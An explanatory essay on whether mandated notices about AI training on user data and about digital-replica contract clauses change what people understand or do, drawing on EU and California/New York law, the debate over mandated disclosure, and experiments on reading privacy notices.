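# Do notices about AI training and digital replicas change what people understand or do?

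## What the notices say and what they ask people to do

Notices about AI training and digital replicas tell people how someone else will use their data, work or likeness, or what rights they have over that use. AI training means adjusting a model by running it over large amounts of material, such as posts, books, images or recordings. A digital replica is a computer-made imitation of a real person's voice or likeness that is hard to tell from the original. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have relied heavily on mandated disclosure, which requires one party to give another information and leaves the decision to the recipient, rather than banning such uses or requiring the person's agreement to each one. Some kinds of notice leave the recipient with much more work than others.

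### Four ordinary cases

In autumn 2025 LinkedIn told all its members in the EU and several other places that from 3 November it would train content-generating models on some of their data. TechRadar's *LinkedIn set to expand AI training on user profiles* quotes the company's support page, which gives "legitimate interest" as the legal ground and adds that members can opt out "anytime". If a member does nothing, the training goes ahead. A member who dislikes the plan has to turn off "Data for Generative AI Improvement" in the privacy settings or fill in an objection form.

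LinkedIn's notice is a fairly good example because two regulators had already pressed the company to improve it. Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, supervises many large technology companies for the whole EU. Its *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) lists clearer notices among the changes LinkedIn made after a review. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office welcomed a simpler opt-out and more time to use it in a September 2025 update to *Our statement on changes to LinkedIn AI data policy* (2024). Meta had sent its European users a comparable notice earlier in 2025. Other platforms do less. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) starts from the observation that companies often change their terms with last-minute notice or none.

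EU copyright law lets an illustrator who shows work on a personal website make a rights reservation, a machine-readable statement that nobody may mine the work for data. No one has to tell the illustrator about this right. The illustrator may hear of it from a hosting company, a professional association or the press, or not at all. To use the right, the illustrator must write the reservation and put it online before a crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) reaches the site.

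When a production company offers a job to a performer, such as a voice actor, the contract may include a replica licence, which lets the company make or use a digital replica of the performer. The performer has to find the term, work out what it permits, and then sign, bargain or turn down the job. Older clauses made this nearly impossible. *AB 2602* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on replica contracts, reproduces one that covers a person's "actual or simulated" voice and likeness "throughout the universe and in perpetuity", with no additional pay.

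The remaining kind of notice concerns an unenforceable term, a contract clause that a court would refuse to apply. An employer might write to a worker, or a landlord to a tenant, to say that such a clause is void. The recipient is meant to stop obeying the clause and to resist if the other side invokes it later, but has nothing to fill in or switch off. California has required employers to send such letters about noncompetes, clauses that forbid a worker to join or start a competitor after leaving. An early draft of AB 2602, which the legislation tracker Legiplex reproduces, would have made companies tell performers in writing, by 1 February 2025, that a defective replica clause was unenforceable. The legislature dropped that duty before it passed the bill.

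### Objecting and reserving under EU law

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), requires a company to have a legal ground for every use of personal data. One ground is consent. Another, in Article 6(1)(f), lets a company use data it needs for a legitimate interest of its own or of a third party, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh that interest. The company does this weighing itself before it starts, without asking anyone's permission. Offering an opt-out does not replace the weighing, so TechRadar slightly oversimplifies when it says legitimate interest lets LinkedIn switch the feature on automatically so long as members can opt out. The Irish regulator saw no need to intervene further, but stated that it "has not approved, or found compliant" LinkedIn's use of the data.

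Under Article 21, a person may object at any time "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation". The company must then stop processing the data unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. Article 21(4) requires the company to bring this right to the person's attention, clearly and separately from other information, no later than its first communication with them.

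According to the Data Protection Commission's *The right to object to processing of personal data*, a person must contact the company and state their grounds, and the company may still refuse if its reasons are strong enough. The right is absolute only against direct marketing. LinkedIn's switch is easier to use because users don't have to give a reason, but a platform that offered only what Article 21(1) requires could ask each user for reasons and refuse some requests.

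These rules may soon change. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that a new Article 88 bis would name legitimate interest in the GDPR as a legal ground for AI development. Developers' interests would still be weighed against those of the people whose data they use, and people could object to any AI processing of their data, whatever its legal ground. Rudl (2026) also reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the right to object stays.

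The privacy group noyb is much more critical of the same draft. In *AI* (2026), it argues that the draft assumes the company's interest prevails, and that mentioning Article 21 adds no safeguard because the article would apply anyway. noyb is right about Article 21 when training rests on legitimate interest. If Cornelißen's reading is correct, the mention would add something only where a company relies on another ground. The draft is not yet law. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations must wait until the European Parliament settles its position, which Rudl expects to happen in February.

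Copyright works differently because it protects works, not personal data. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*, this applies to commercial mining too. Under Article 4(3), the permission does not apply if the rightholder has "expressly reserved" the work "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content online. The miner then needs a licence or another exception. Article 3 contains a separate exception for scientific research by research organisations, and rightholders cannot override it with a reservation.

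So a creator who stays silent has, in effect, allowed mining. Bersh, in *An Exceptional Formality Under Berne*, objects that this reverses an old principle. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, protection arises when someone creates a work, and no country may make it depend on a formality. Whether or not the objection is right as treaty law, it identifies a practical burden, since the illustrator loses protection against mining by failing to file a statement that nobody had to tell them about.

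The statement is usually a robots.txt file, a plain text file at a fixed address on a website. It lists crawlers and the parts of the site each should not visit. A compliant crawler reads the file first and skips those parts. The file does not block crawlers, so one whose operator ignores it can still get the pages. Article 4(3) can attach legal consequences to ignoring the request, but the directive does not name robots.txt or any other format, so there is room for dispute over which formats are "appropriate".

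The file also applies to only one site, so it does nothing about copies of the same drawing elsewhere. Only the site's operator can change it, so most people who publish on somebody else's platform can't. A site owner who lists crawlers by name also needs to know what each one is called.

### When a replica clause fails

California's AB 2602, now Labor Code section 927, applies to agreements for personal or professional services. It makes a replica clause unenforceable if the clause meets all of the conditions listed in the section.

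1. The clause allows a digital replica of the person's voice or likeness in place of work that the person would otherwise have performed in person.
2. The clause lacks "a reasonably specific description of the intended uses" of the replica. Even a clause with no description survives, however, if the uses fit the terms of the contract and the fundamental character of the original recording or photography.
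3. The person had neither of two kinds of representation. One is a lawyer who negotiated the replica licence, with the commercial terms stated clearly and conspicuously in a writing that the person signed or initialled. The other is a union for that line of work whose collective agreement expressly addresses digital replicas.

The word "all" carries the whole rule. Write R for a replica that replaces in-person work, D for an adequate description, C for uses consistent with the contract and the recording, L for the lawyer with conspicuous signed terms, and U for the union with a replica agreement. Then

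clause fails = R and not D and not C and not L and not U.

The clause is enforceable if any one of D, C, L or U holds. A voice actor with no lawyer and no union can sign a binding licence if it describes the uses with reasonable specificity. An actor whose lawyer negotiated the licence can be bound without that description, provided that the commercial terms are conspicuous and the actor initialled them. Union membership counts only if the collective agreement covers replicas. The clause fails only when an unrepresented actor signed a broadly worded clause and the replica performance is both new and outside the character of the original work.

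Lawyers read the section this way. According to the Daily Journal's *California enacts new protections against digital replicas created by generative artificial intelligence*, the clause fails only if all three conditions are true. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *State laws regulating AI in entertainment industry* (2025), the contract must include a description unless a lawyer or union represented the person. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602* (2024) also joins the missing description and the missing representation with "and".

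The bill's supporters promised a stronger rule than the one the California legislature enacted. The Assembly committee quotes the bill's author as saying that it would require "informed consent and proper representation", and the committee's own commentary states that even specific clauses would fail unless the performer had a lawyer or union. But the draft the committee was analysing voided a clause only "if both" defects were present, meaning that the clause lacked a specific description and the performer lacked representation. The enacted law also requires both defects, so it does not void a specific clause merely because the performer had no lawyer or union.

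New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025) gives the text of General Obligations Law section 5-302, which has the same three conditions as California's law and the same exception for consistent uses. It took effect in January 2025, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *New York*. Much of its wording matches the amendments that the California committee proposed in April 2024, but the condition on lawyers has an awkward addition. It applies where the person was "not" represented by counsel "and the licensing terms are not stated clearly and conspicuously". Taken literally, this would save a contract clause if the person had a lawyer and the terms were unclear, but not if the person had a lawyer and the terms were clear. The sensible reading drops the second "not", which makes New York's test the same as California's.

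For someone without a lawyer or a union, the main protection in both states is a disclosure duty: the contract must include a description. Neither statute sets a minimum fee, a maximum term or a time for reflection, and neither requires the performer to have read the description. Oddly, the requirement that terms be conspicuous and signed applies only to performers who have a lawyer, so an unrepresented performer's description can sit in the middle of a long contract. New York's Fashion Workers Act goes further for models by requiring their management companies to get separate written consent.

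California's section also covers older contracts, because it applies to any replica performance from 1 January 2025 onward, whenever the contract was signed. An actor who signed a broad clause years earlier may therefore have a replica term that is already void for new work. Few performers will notice this, and the bill no longer requires anyone to notify them.

### Three tests

A notice can "work" in three ways, each of which needs different evidence. It changes *understanding* if recipients know something relevant that they would not have known without it. It changes *action* if they then do something different, or do the same thing for a new reason. It has an *effect* if that action alters what happens to their data, work or likeness.

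| Notice | Understanding | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform will train on posts | The member knows about the training and the opt-out | Turns the setting off, or objects | The company leaves the data out |
| Creator may reserve work | The creator knows that silence permits mining | Publishes a reservation | Miners keep away, or have to pay |
| Contract describes a replica | The performer can state what the replica may do | Refuses, bargains, or signs knowingly | The terms or the uses change |
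| A clause is void | The worker or tenant knows a court would not apply it | Disregards or contests it | The other side stops relying on it |

Whether someone acts on a notice is weak evidence of whether they understood it. A LinkedIn member may understand the notice and not mind the training, so a low opt-out rate cannot by itself show whether members are content or don't understand. Another member may opt out in the belief that this removes old posts from the training data, but TechRadar's *LinkedIn set to start to train its AI on member profiles* reports that opting out covers only data collected afterwards, while earlier data stay in the training environment. That member would get only part of what they wanted.

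By contrast, a worker who learns from a notice that a noncompete is void can take a new job without any form or setting recording that the notice played a part. When a performer acts on a notice and nothing changes, the reason is mostly a lack of bargaining power. An actor who understands a replica description and asks for a narrower one may find that the company prefers to hire somebody else.

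## The argument that mandated disclosure fails, and the replies

An actor who understands a replica clause but cannot change it illustrates a general complaint about mandated disclosure. The best-known critics of mandated disclosure are two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar of Chicago and Carl Schneider of Michigan. Their article *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) argued that the technique regularly fails and that the failure is inherent in it. They expanded the article into a book in 2014. Their examples were loans, medical consent, police warnings and software contracts, but their reasons are general enough to cover LinkedIn members and voice actors.

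They don't deny that information helps people decide. They object to mandated disclosure as a way of regulating.

### The case, premise by premise

The argument's central premise is that people do not notice, read, understand or use disclosures. Many never learn that the information exists, or doubt that it is worth finding. Those who find it face long documents in difficult language, and almost nobody opens online contract terms. Those who do read haven't seen the earlier cases an expert has, so they can't tell which facts matter. Researchers can test these claims by counting how many people open a page and checking what readers remember.

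Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that people often don't want to make the decision. In one study they cite, patients scored 80 out of 100 on wanting information and 33 on wanting to make their own medical decisions. This claim is also empirical, but a finding about patients may not apply to people choosing a privacy setting.

The premise about accumulation concerns the number of disclosures people face, not the length of each one. Ben-Shahar and Schneider invent a man called Chris who reads every disclosure he meets in a day, starting with his vitamins and the toaster cord, and doesn't get to the evening's football game until the third quarter. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of the book, Ben-Shahar (2014) gives a real example. The US consumer finance regulator designed a mortgage form that did well in its laboratory tests, but at an actual closing it is one of at least 50 forms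 the borrower gets. Ben-Shahar compares attention to a common pasture that every lawmaker uses without counting the loss to the others. How much attention one more notice takes from the rest is an empirical question, and Chris's day illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it.

The remaining premise explains why lawmakers keep choosing disclosure. Disclosure looks cheap, because the government spends almost nothing and the cost seems to fall on the party that caused the trouble. It also offends few people. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968 by 92 votes to none. When a disclosure disappoints, lawmakers can always decide that it needs more content, so mandates grow. The votes are on record, but the motives are inferred, and California's legislature provided a counterexample when it dropped the letters about void replica clauses from AB 2602. The premise also explains the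 popularity of disclosure better than its failure, because a rule that lawmakers adopt for lazy reasons might still work.

The conclusion that failure is "inherent" goes beyond this evidence. It depends on how many conditions a disclosure has to meet and on what counts as failing. Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, agrees with "roughly 85%" of what Ben-Shahar and Schneider say but points out that they never state a criterion for success, and that "every disclosure is a failure" if the bar is set high enough.

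### A notice as a chain of steps

Ben-Shahar and Schneider write that success requires an "impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" by lawmakers, disclosers and recipients. Arithmetic shows how much the length matters. For the recipient of a notice about a right or a choice, the final share is a product:

share helped = reach × reading × understanding × wish to act × ability to act × action × action honoured.

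Each factor is a share of the people who got through every earlier step, so "understanding" means the share of readers who understand. The table follows a training notice that a platform sends to a million members. All the numbers in it are invented.

| Step | What has to happen | Share of those left | Members left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | The message arrives and the member sees it | 80% | 800,000 |
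| Reading | The member reads the part that matters | 10% | 80,000 |
| Understanding | The member grasps the use and the choice | 50% | 40,000 |
| Wish to act | The member wants to keep the data out | 40% | 16,000 |
| Ability to act | The member can find and use the setting | 75% | 12,000 |
| Action | The member actually does it | 50% | 6,000 |
| Action honoured | The company leaves the data out | 90% | 5,400 |

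No share in the table is absurdly low, yet only 0.54% of members end up with their data excluded. If the platform rewrote the notice so that every reader understood it, the number excluded would double to 10,800, which is still about 1% of members.

If only one in a thousand of the members reached had read the notice, the same chain would end with 54 people, and perfect clarity would raise that to 108. The gain from improving one step equals the improvement multiplied by all the other shares, so it is small when any of those shares is close to zero. The final share also can't exceed the smallest share in the chain.

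The steps can also interfere with each other. A fuller explanation may help those who read it but discourage others from starting, which is why Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers have no good answer to how much a disclosure should contain.

The share who want to act needs separate treatment, because a low figure may only mean that members don't mind the training. A notice fails only the people who would object if they understood. If the invented 40% held for all million members, 400,000 would want their data left out, and the notice would have served about 1.4% of them. Readers probably care more than non-readers, so this kind of calculation overstates how many people the notice fails.

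Different notices are weak at different steps. LinkedIn's members have a simple choice and a switch to make it with, so the objection that people lack expertise counts for less than it does with a mortgage. But the message competes with everything else in the inbox, so the likely bottleneck is whether members read it. A voice actor signs few replica licences and has a strong reason to read each one, so the objection that people receive too many disclosures is weaker there. The actor's main difficulty is being able to act on what the licence says. Nobody has to notify the illustrator, so a notice may have almost no chance of reaching them, whatever its wording.

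### What the critics' opponents answer

Radin (2014), in *Less Than I Wanted To Know*, accepts that people read and understand disclosures badly, but asks why Ben-Shahar and Schneider attack only the ones the law requires. Many mandates respond to fine print that firms wrote for their own benefit. People read and understand that fine print badly too, and firms take advantage of this. Radin asks whether people should be left to deal with bad boilerplate on their own once the mandates are gone.

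Under section 927, California's replica statute, the lack of a specific description helps to make a clause unenforceable, whether or not the actor read it. If California repealed that requirement, actors would still receive contracts, and some would again contain clauses covering their voice "throughout the universe". Ben-Shahar tells people who ask for a replacement for mandated disclosure that little is lost by abandoning something that does not work. That may be true of a leaflet, but it is not true of section 927.

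Several other replies appeared in The Regulatory Review's *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015), a series of essays on the book. Lauren Willis agrees that disclosure has failed but thinks Ben-Shahar and Schneider overlook the underlying problem, which is weak regulation. Willis calls disclosure "a fig leaf for not regulating" and argues that people dislike burdensome decisions, but that the law creates the burden by letting firms bind customers to terms that no customer would expect. Drafting and redrafting terms is worth the effort for a firm that makes thousands of sales, but bargaining over each term is not worth it for any customer.

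Applied to training data, Willis's diagnosis points to the rule behind the notice. EU law lets the use go ahead when people stay silent, so a LinkedIn member has to read something and an illustrator has to publish a reservation. Better notices would not change that. But notices may still be useful while the law stays as it is, and Willis's account offers little guidance on which ones are worth keeping.

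Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book, makes the most careful case against giving up on disclosure. Bubb separates deliberate from automatic thinking, and argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider refute only disclosures that supply facts for deliberate thinking. Other disclosures change behaviour by making something vivid or hard to ignore. When Starbucks had to post calorie counts, average calories per purchase fell by 6%, although a survey found no significant improvement in customers' knowledge of the counts. In terms of the three tests, a notice can change action without changing understanding.

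Bubb also points out that a vivid warning pushes everyone the same way, including people whose beliefs were already accurate. In survey data that Bubb reanalysed, 41.5% of smokers underestimated the risk of dying from smoking. A label that raised every smoker's estimate would make the other 58.5% less accurate. Such warnings therefore suit cases where the regulator knows what most people ought to do, and Bubb adds that a plain ban or requirement will often work better in those cases. They suit AI training poorly because some members object to it and others don't, and an alarming notice would push those who don't object to opt out for no good reason.

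Bubb wants each disclosure tested against its alternatives, with no presumption either way. After Los Angeles made restaurants post hygiene grades, food-borne illness fell by 20%, but a later study found no health benefit from similar grades in San Diego and New York. Ben-Shahar and Schneider take the mixed record as a sign that accurate grading is hard, whereas Bubb wants to know what Los Angeles did differently. Bubb expects proper testing to lead to the repeal of many mandates.

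In *Response to Disclosurites*, published in The Regulatory Review, Ben-Shahar and Schneider tell supporters of disclosure that its few modest successes are "dwarfed" by the major failures, and that a generation of simplification has achieved very little. That is a fair reason to expect little from a new notice, but a weaker reason to rule one out in advance, because the failures they catalogue come largely from complicated, unfamiliar decisions, and a single switch is simple and familiar. Bubb is more convincing on this point, but Bubb's remedy depends on field tests, which Bubb says regulators seldom run.

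### Routes that need few readers

The chain of steps assumes that each person helped has read the notice. Defenders of disclosure describe three ways around this.

#### An informed minority

Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued in 1979 that a market can protect people who never read contracts if enough other buyers do. Sellers who can't tell the two groups apart must offer everyone the terms the readers insist on. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) tested whether the software market has enough readers for this to work.

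A simplified version shows how many readers the argument needs. Let a seller earn a margin *m* on each buyer, let a better term cost *c* per buyer, and let a share *i* of buyers leave if the term is missing. With the term, the seller earns *m* − *c* on everyone. Without it, the seller earns *m* on the share 1 − *i* who stay. The better term pays only if *m* − *c* > (1 − *i*)*m*, which simplifies to

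*i* > *c* / *m*.

If a third of buyers are informed, as in one of Schwartz and Wilde's own examples, a seller gains by adding any term those buyers insist on that costs less than a third of the margin. Bakos and colleagues found that only one or two software shoppers in a thousand opened the licence. At two in a thousand, the term would have to cost less than 2 cents on a margin of $10. Using an estimated cost for maintenance and support, they concluded that a seller would do better to lose every informed buyer than to offer that term. They thought this would probably hold even with ten to a hundred times as many informed buyers.

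AI training notices have a further problem because the opt-out lets the company identify the readers, exclude the data of those who object and keep using everyone else's. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe the same design in a Comcast contract, which let customers escape an arbitration clause by notifying the company but gave no benefit to those who didn't. An informed minority could discipline a platform only if enough of them closed their accounts to hurt the business, and people who can opt out have less reason to do that.

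Replica licences fail the same condition for a different reason. Each performer signs alone, so a company can narrow the clause for an actor who complains and keep the broad version for the next one. The mechanism might work if a studio used one form for everybody and refused to amend it, because each refusal to sign would then count against the form. But refusals would also have to be expensive for the studio.

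#### Firms that change what they must publish

Craswell distinguishes "static" disclosures, which help people choose among the products on offer, from "dynamic" ones, which give sellers a reason to improve their products. A dynamic disclosure can succeed even if buyers are wrong about current quality, as long as their opinion of a seller rises or falls when that seller gets better or worse, ideally by the same amount.

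Firms sometimes improve after mandated disclosure even when customers barely respond. Ginger Zhe Jin notes in The Regulatory Review that large water utilities cut their violations by 30 to 44% after they had to publish contaminant levels, though few households can switch supplier. Jin attributes this to the fear of looking bad, and adds that a firm that has to disclose a problem can no longer claim ignorance of it. Charles Howland, a lawyer at the US Environmental Protection Agency, reports in *Are Mandated Environmental, Health and Safety Risk Disclosures Really as Bad*, also in The Regulatory Review, that many companies gathered the relevant data on chemicals only when the law made them publish it.

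A typical training notice gives the public little to hold against a company. It announces a practice and a way to opt out, but includes no figure that people could compare from year to year. Article 21(4) of the GDPR does not require companies to publish how many people objected or how many objections they refused. Publishing those figures would be a much better way to create public pressure, since they could embarrass a company. With current notices, the pressure comes mostly from the announcement itself.

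Replica licences are private contracts, and neither California nor New York requires anyone to publish them, so a studio with harsh terms has little reason to fear looking bad. Howland's point about gathering information may still apply, because a company has to decide what it wants the replica for before it can write a reasonably specific description. If courts hold the company to the uses it described, the actor gains some protection even without reading the clause. A company can weaken this effect by describing many uses.

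#### People who read for others

Howland also notes that campaign groups and experts can interpret chemical data for residents who can't. Ben-Shahar and Schneider are sceptical, saying that watchdogs can get information without a mandate and often rely on their own product tests.

Their objection is much weaker for AI training. A consumer magazine can test a toaster, but nobody outside a platform can easily tell from using it whether it trains models on members' posts. Journalists and privacy groups therefore depend on what the company discloses. The same notice goes to millions of people, so one competent reader can help all of them. TechRadar's readers could learn about LinkedIn's plan, its start date and how to opt out even if they had ignored the company's own message. However, an article like this helps only with the early steps. Its readers must still want to object, find the switch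 and use it. A lawyer or campaign group that challenges the training itself can skip those steps, but only if the law gives it grounds.

With replica licences, the outside reader has to be working for the performer before the performer signs. Journalists seldom see the contract, but a lawyer or a union can read it in time and may be able to bargain over it. The performers who depend most on the written description have neither a lawyer nor a union, so they can't get this help unless somebody offers to read contracts for people who are not yet clients or members.

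## Experiments on reading and understanding notices

The million-member example used invented shares, but researchers have measured some of the real ones in experiments. They show participants a notice, or one of several versions of it, and check whether participants read it, what they understood and what they chose. Most of these experiments used ordinary privacy policies, and only a few concern AI training.

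### Reading

The usual reference point is *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2016), an experiment that invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Of these, 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. The policy would take about half an hour to read at a normal adult speed, but the people who opened it spent 73 seconds on average. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would take at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. 98% of participants missed the clauses that let NameDrop share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency and take their first-born child as payment.

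About 7% of participants declined the terms, so most of them must have had some other reason. Those who declined also spent 90 seconds longer on the terms than those who agreed. Reading the terms may discourage people from agreeing, or wary people may read more. Participants weren't assigned to read or skip the terms, so the results fit either explanation.

Length is only part of why people skip notices. In an experiment by Svirsky (2025), participants were offered a 50-cent bonus and could click to learn whether taking it meant giving up the privacy of their Facebook profile. 56% didn't click, and only 40% ended up keeping the profile private. Yet Svirsky also found people willing to give up nearly an hour's wages to stay private, so some of those who didn't click apparently preferred not to know. A training notice that puts the important part behind a "learn more" link lets readers avoid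 it in the same way, and a low opt-out rate would then partly reflect avoidance.

### Understanding

Omri Ben-Shahar, a critic of mandated disclosure, and Adam Chilton tested whether better drafting helps. They circulated the paper before they had any data because they worried that readers would distrust results that matched Ben-Shahar's published views. Their respondents believed they were taking a survey to help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. A control group saw a blank screen, and everyone else saw one of six versions of the same privacy disclosure. The versions ranged from one that followed none of the recommended drafting practices, such as clear titles, concrete examples and a readable font, to one that followed all of them. The survey then asked about risky sexual behaviour.

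Ben-Shahar and Chilton's *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016) found that simplification techniques had "little or no effect" on comprehension, on willingness to share personal information or on what people thought their rights were. The disclosure warned that the researchers would sell the data, give it to insurance companies and not lock it up. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, respondents were nonetheless pleased with the policy, and so was the group that saw a blank screen. Probably few people took in any version. If so, the experiment shows that better drafting doesn't help when people ignore a notice, but it is much weaker evidence about how drafting affects people who read one.

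Another experiment described by the University of Chicago Law School comes closer to that second question. Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 American users of email and social media excerpts from privacy policies about Google's analysis of email and Facebook's facial recognition. Some read older wording that had been criticised as too vague, and others read explicit current wording. Participants seem to have read the excerpts closely, but the wording made no measurable difference. Many thought they had agreed to practices they found "highly intrusive", even after reading the vague version. Strahilevitz's explanation is that ordinary readers draw on their own experience and beliefs, and may assume that companies have the authority to do intrusive things.

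British results are a little more encouraging. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation that had run six online experiments for the UK government, concluded in a guide for online businesses (2019) that presentation can make a real difference to whether people open terms and understand them. Ofcom's *Improving users' understanding of where and how their data is used* (2024) reports a later trial that the same team ran for the UK communications regulator. A nationally representative sample of UK adults signed up to WeConnect, a simulated social media platform. The control group saw an ordinary sign-up page. The other groups saw a message that either made the data collected more prominent or explained who would get it and why. Half of these groups also had to choose who could receive each kind of data.

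Méndez and Such (2026), in *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies*, changed the whole format. They recruited 600 UK residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept 454 of them for analysis. Each person saw the privacy policy of OpenAI or TikTok in one of five formats:

- the plain text;
- a "nutrition label", which is a table of data types against uses and recipients;
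- the same label with a link to the text;
- an interactive chart beside the text;
- a scrolling story, which explains the policy with animations beside the text and ends with the same chart.

Participants had to spend at least 90 seconds with the policy. They then judged whether eight statements about it were true or false, and could look up the answers.

| Experiment | What people saw | Correct answers |
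|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Ordinary sign-up page | 73.4% |
| Ofcom | Page with a message | 74.7% |
| Ofcom | Message and a choice for each kind of data | 77.9% |
| Méndez and Such | Interactive chart | 72.7% |
| Méndez and Such | Plain text | 73.6% |
| Méndez and Such | Scrolling story | 75.5% |
| Méndez and Such | Label with link to text | 75.6% |
| Méndez and Such | Label alone | 78.1% |

In the Ofcom trial, the message alone reduced wrong answers by about one in twenty. Adding the choice reduced them by about one in six. The researchers suspect the choice helped because it required at least three more clicks, which slowed people down. It also led more people to drop out, 22.0% in the groups with a choice against 17.3% in the others.

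Dropping out can raise the average score if the people who leave understand least. If the additional dropouts would have got half the answers right, their absence alone would raise the average by about 1.4 points. They would have had to score about zero to account for the whole 4.5-point gain, so most of the improvement is probably real.

Gains in understanding were smaller in the format experiment. Only the label on its own did reliably better than the scrolling story. It led by 2.5 percentage points on eight questions, which is one more correct answer for every five readers. The comparison between the story and plain text is too noisy to interpret. The story's average score is two percentage points higher, but in Méndez and Such's statistical model, the odds of a correct answer are slightly higher for text.

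Readers liked the scrolling story much more than the text. On five-point scales, they rated it 2.90 for engagement, against 2.25 for the text, and 3.45 for clarity, against 2.94. They also reported less mental effort. A format can therefore feel clearer without teaching people noticeably more, so a company that tests its notices by asking users whether they are clear could easily overestimate how much users understand.

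### Choosing

The choices in the Ofcom trial varied far more than the comprehension scores. About 60% of those who could choose shared their gender only with the platform, and about 25% also shared it with commercial partners. The figures for region were almost the same. On a normal sign-up page, these people would have had to share everything or leave.

One group first made these choices and then read that the platform would tailor their experience using people of the same age, gender and region. After that message, 84.3% of them changed who could see their region at least once. Choosing also made people feel more in control (70.1%, compared with 55.4% of the control group).

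These figures do not establish which privacy settings people would choose on a real platform, since participants had no friends or content to lose on WeConnect. They do show that a notice can be attached to a decision people must make before continuing. LinkedIn doesn't require such a decision. Its notice arrives separately from the setting, and members can ignore both.

### Notices about AI training

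Two lines of research deal with AI training directly. The first uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five experiments in which some players learned that their decisions would train an AI. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and players who thought they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share.

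That result left open which part of the message mattered. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) distinguished three possibilities. People who consent to training may differ from those who don't, knowing about the training may be enough to change behaviour, or people may have to read how their data will be used. The first experiment varied whether players could opt in and whether they could read an explanation. Most players opted in, and most didn't read the explanation. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like players who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. The second experiment compared brief and detailed explanations, and found similar reading times and changes in behaviour for both.

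Players chose whether to read the explanation, so those who read it may have cared more about fairness to start with. If so, the explanation had less effect than the comparison suggests. Either way, most players agreed to AI training without reading what it involved, so a high opt-in rate is poor evidence that people understood what they agreed to. This matters for any law that would replace an opt-out with a consent button.

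The second line of research concerns the opt-out setting itself. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Each person imagined using a new chatbot and rated four of nine privacy controls, such as deleting a conversation, using the chatbot without an account or opting out of model training. The training opt-out had a one-sentence description based on wording in existing apps.

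People rated the training opt-out lower than the option to delete a conversation. The odds of a higher rating were 69% lower for willingness to use the chatbot and 75% lower for how protected people felt, the worst result of the nine. These figures compare one control with another, so they don't show that offering an opt-out is worse than offering nothing. People may have welcomed the opt-out but welcomed deletion more.

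Participants' written explanations are more informative than their ratings. Many didn't understand what the setting did. One wrote, "I don't really know enough about how AI models are trained", and another couldn't tell whether the data would train only their own chatbot or everyone's. Some feared that their words would turn up in other people's conversations whatever they chose. Among those who did understand, 24 objected to giving a company valuable data for free, and the opt-out didn't fully resolve that objection. The opt-out also made many participants worry for the first time that the company might train on their conversations by default.

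A notice can therefore tell people about the training but leave them unsure what the switch does. Across all nine controls, 34% of participants also doubted that privacy controls would work as promised. Someone who thinks the company will ignore the setting has little reason to look for it, so distrust can reduce opt-outs even when the company honours every one.

### Warning only about bad surprises

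People have limited attention, so a notice might work better if it left out everything they already expect. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (Ayres and Schwartz, 2014) bases a legal proposal on this idea. The problem it addresses is "term optimism", which means that customers expect a contract's terms to be more favorable than they are. Companies have a reason to correct customers who are too pessimistic, because pessimism loses sales, but no reason to correct the optimists.

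Under the proposal, large sellers would periodically survey their customers to learn what they think the contract provides. A term at least as good as the median customer expects would bind everyone, even if it appeared deep in the fine print. A worse term would bind people only if it were in a warning box that had a standard government border and listed the most important surprises at the top.

Ayres and Schwartz surveyed 242 Facebook users about the site's terms. Many terms met or exceeded the users' expectations, but most respondents were too optimistic about several others, including how private their "public" posts were. This shows that a survey can be used to find the terms that need a warning, but not that a warning works, because the survey measured only what respondents expected.

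Ben-Shahar and Chilton's experiment also covered warning boxes of this kind, with no better results. This is discouraging but not decisive, because Ayres and Schwartz expect people to learn what the border means by seeing it in many contracts, and participants in a single survey don't have time to learn it.

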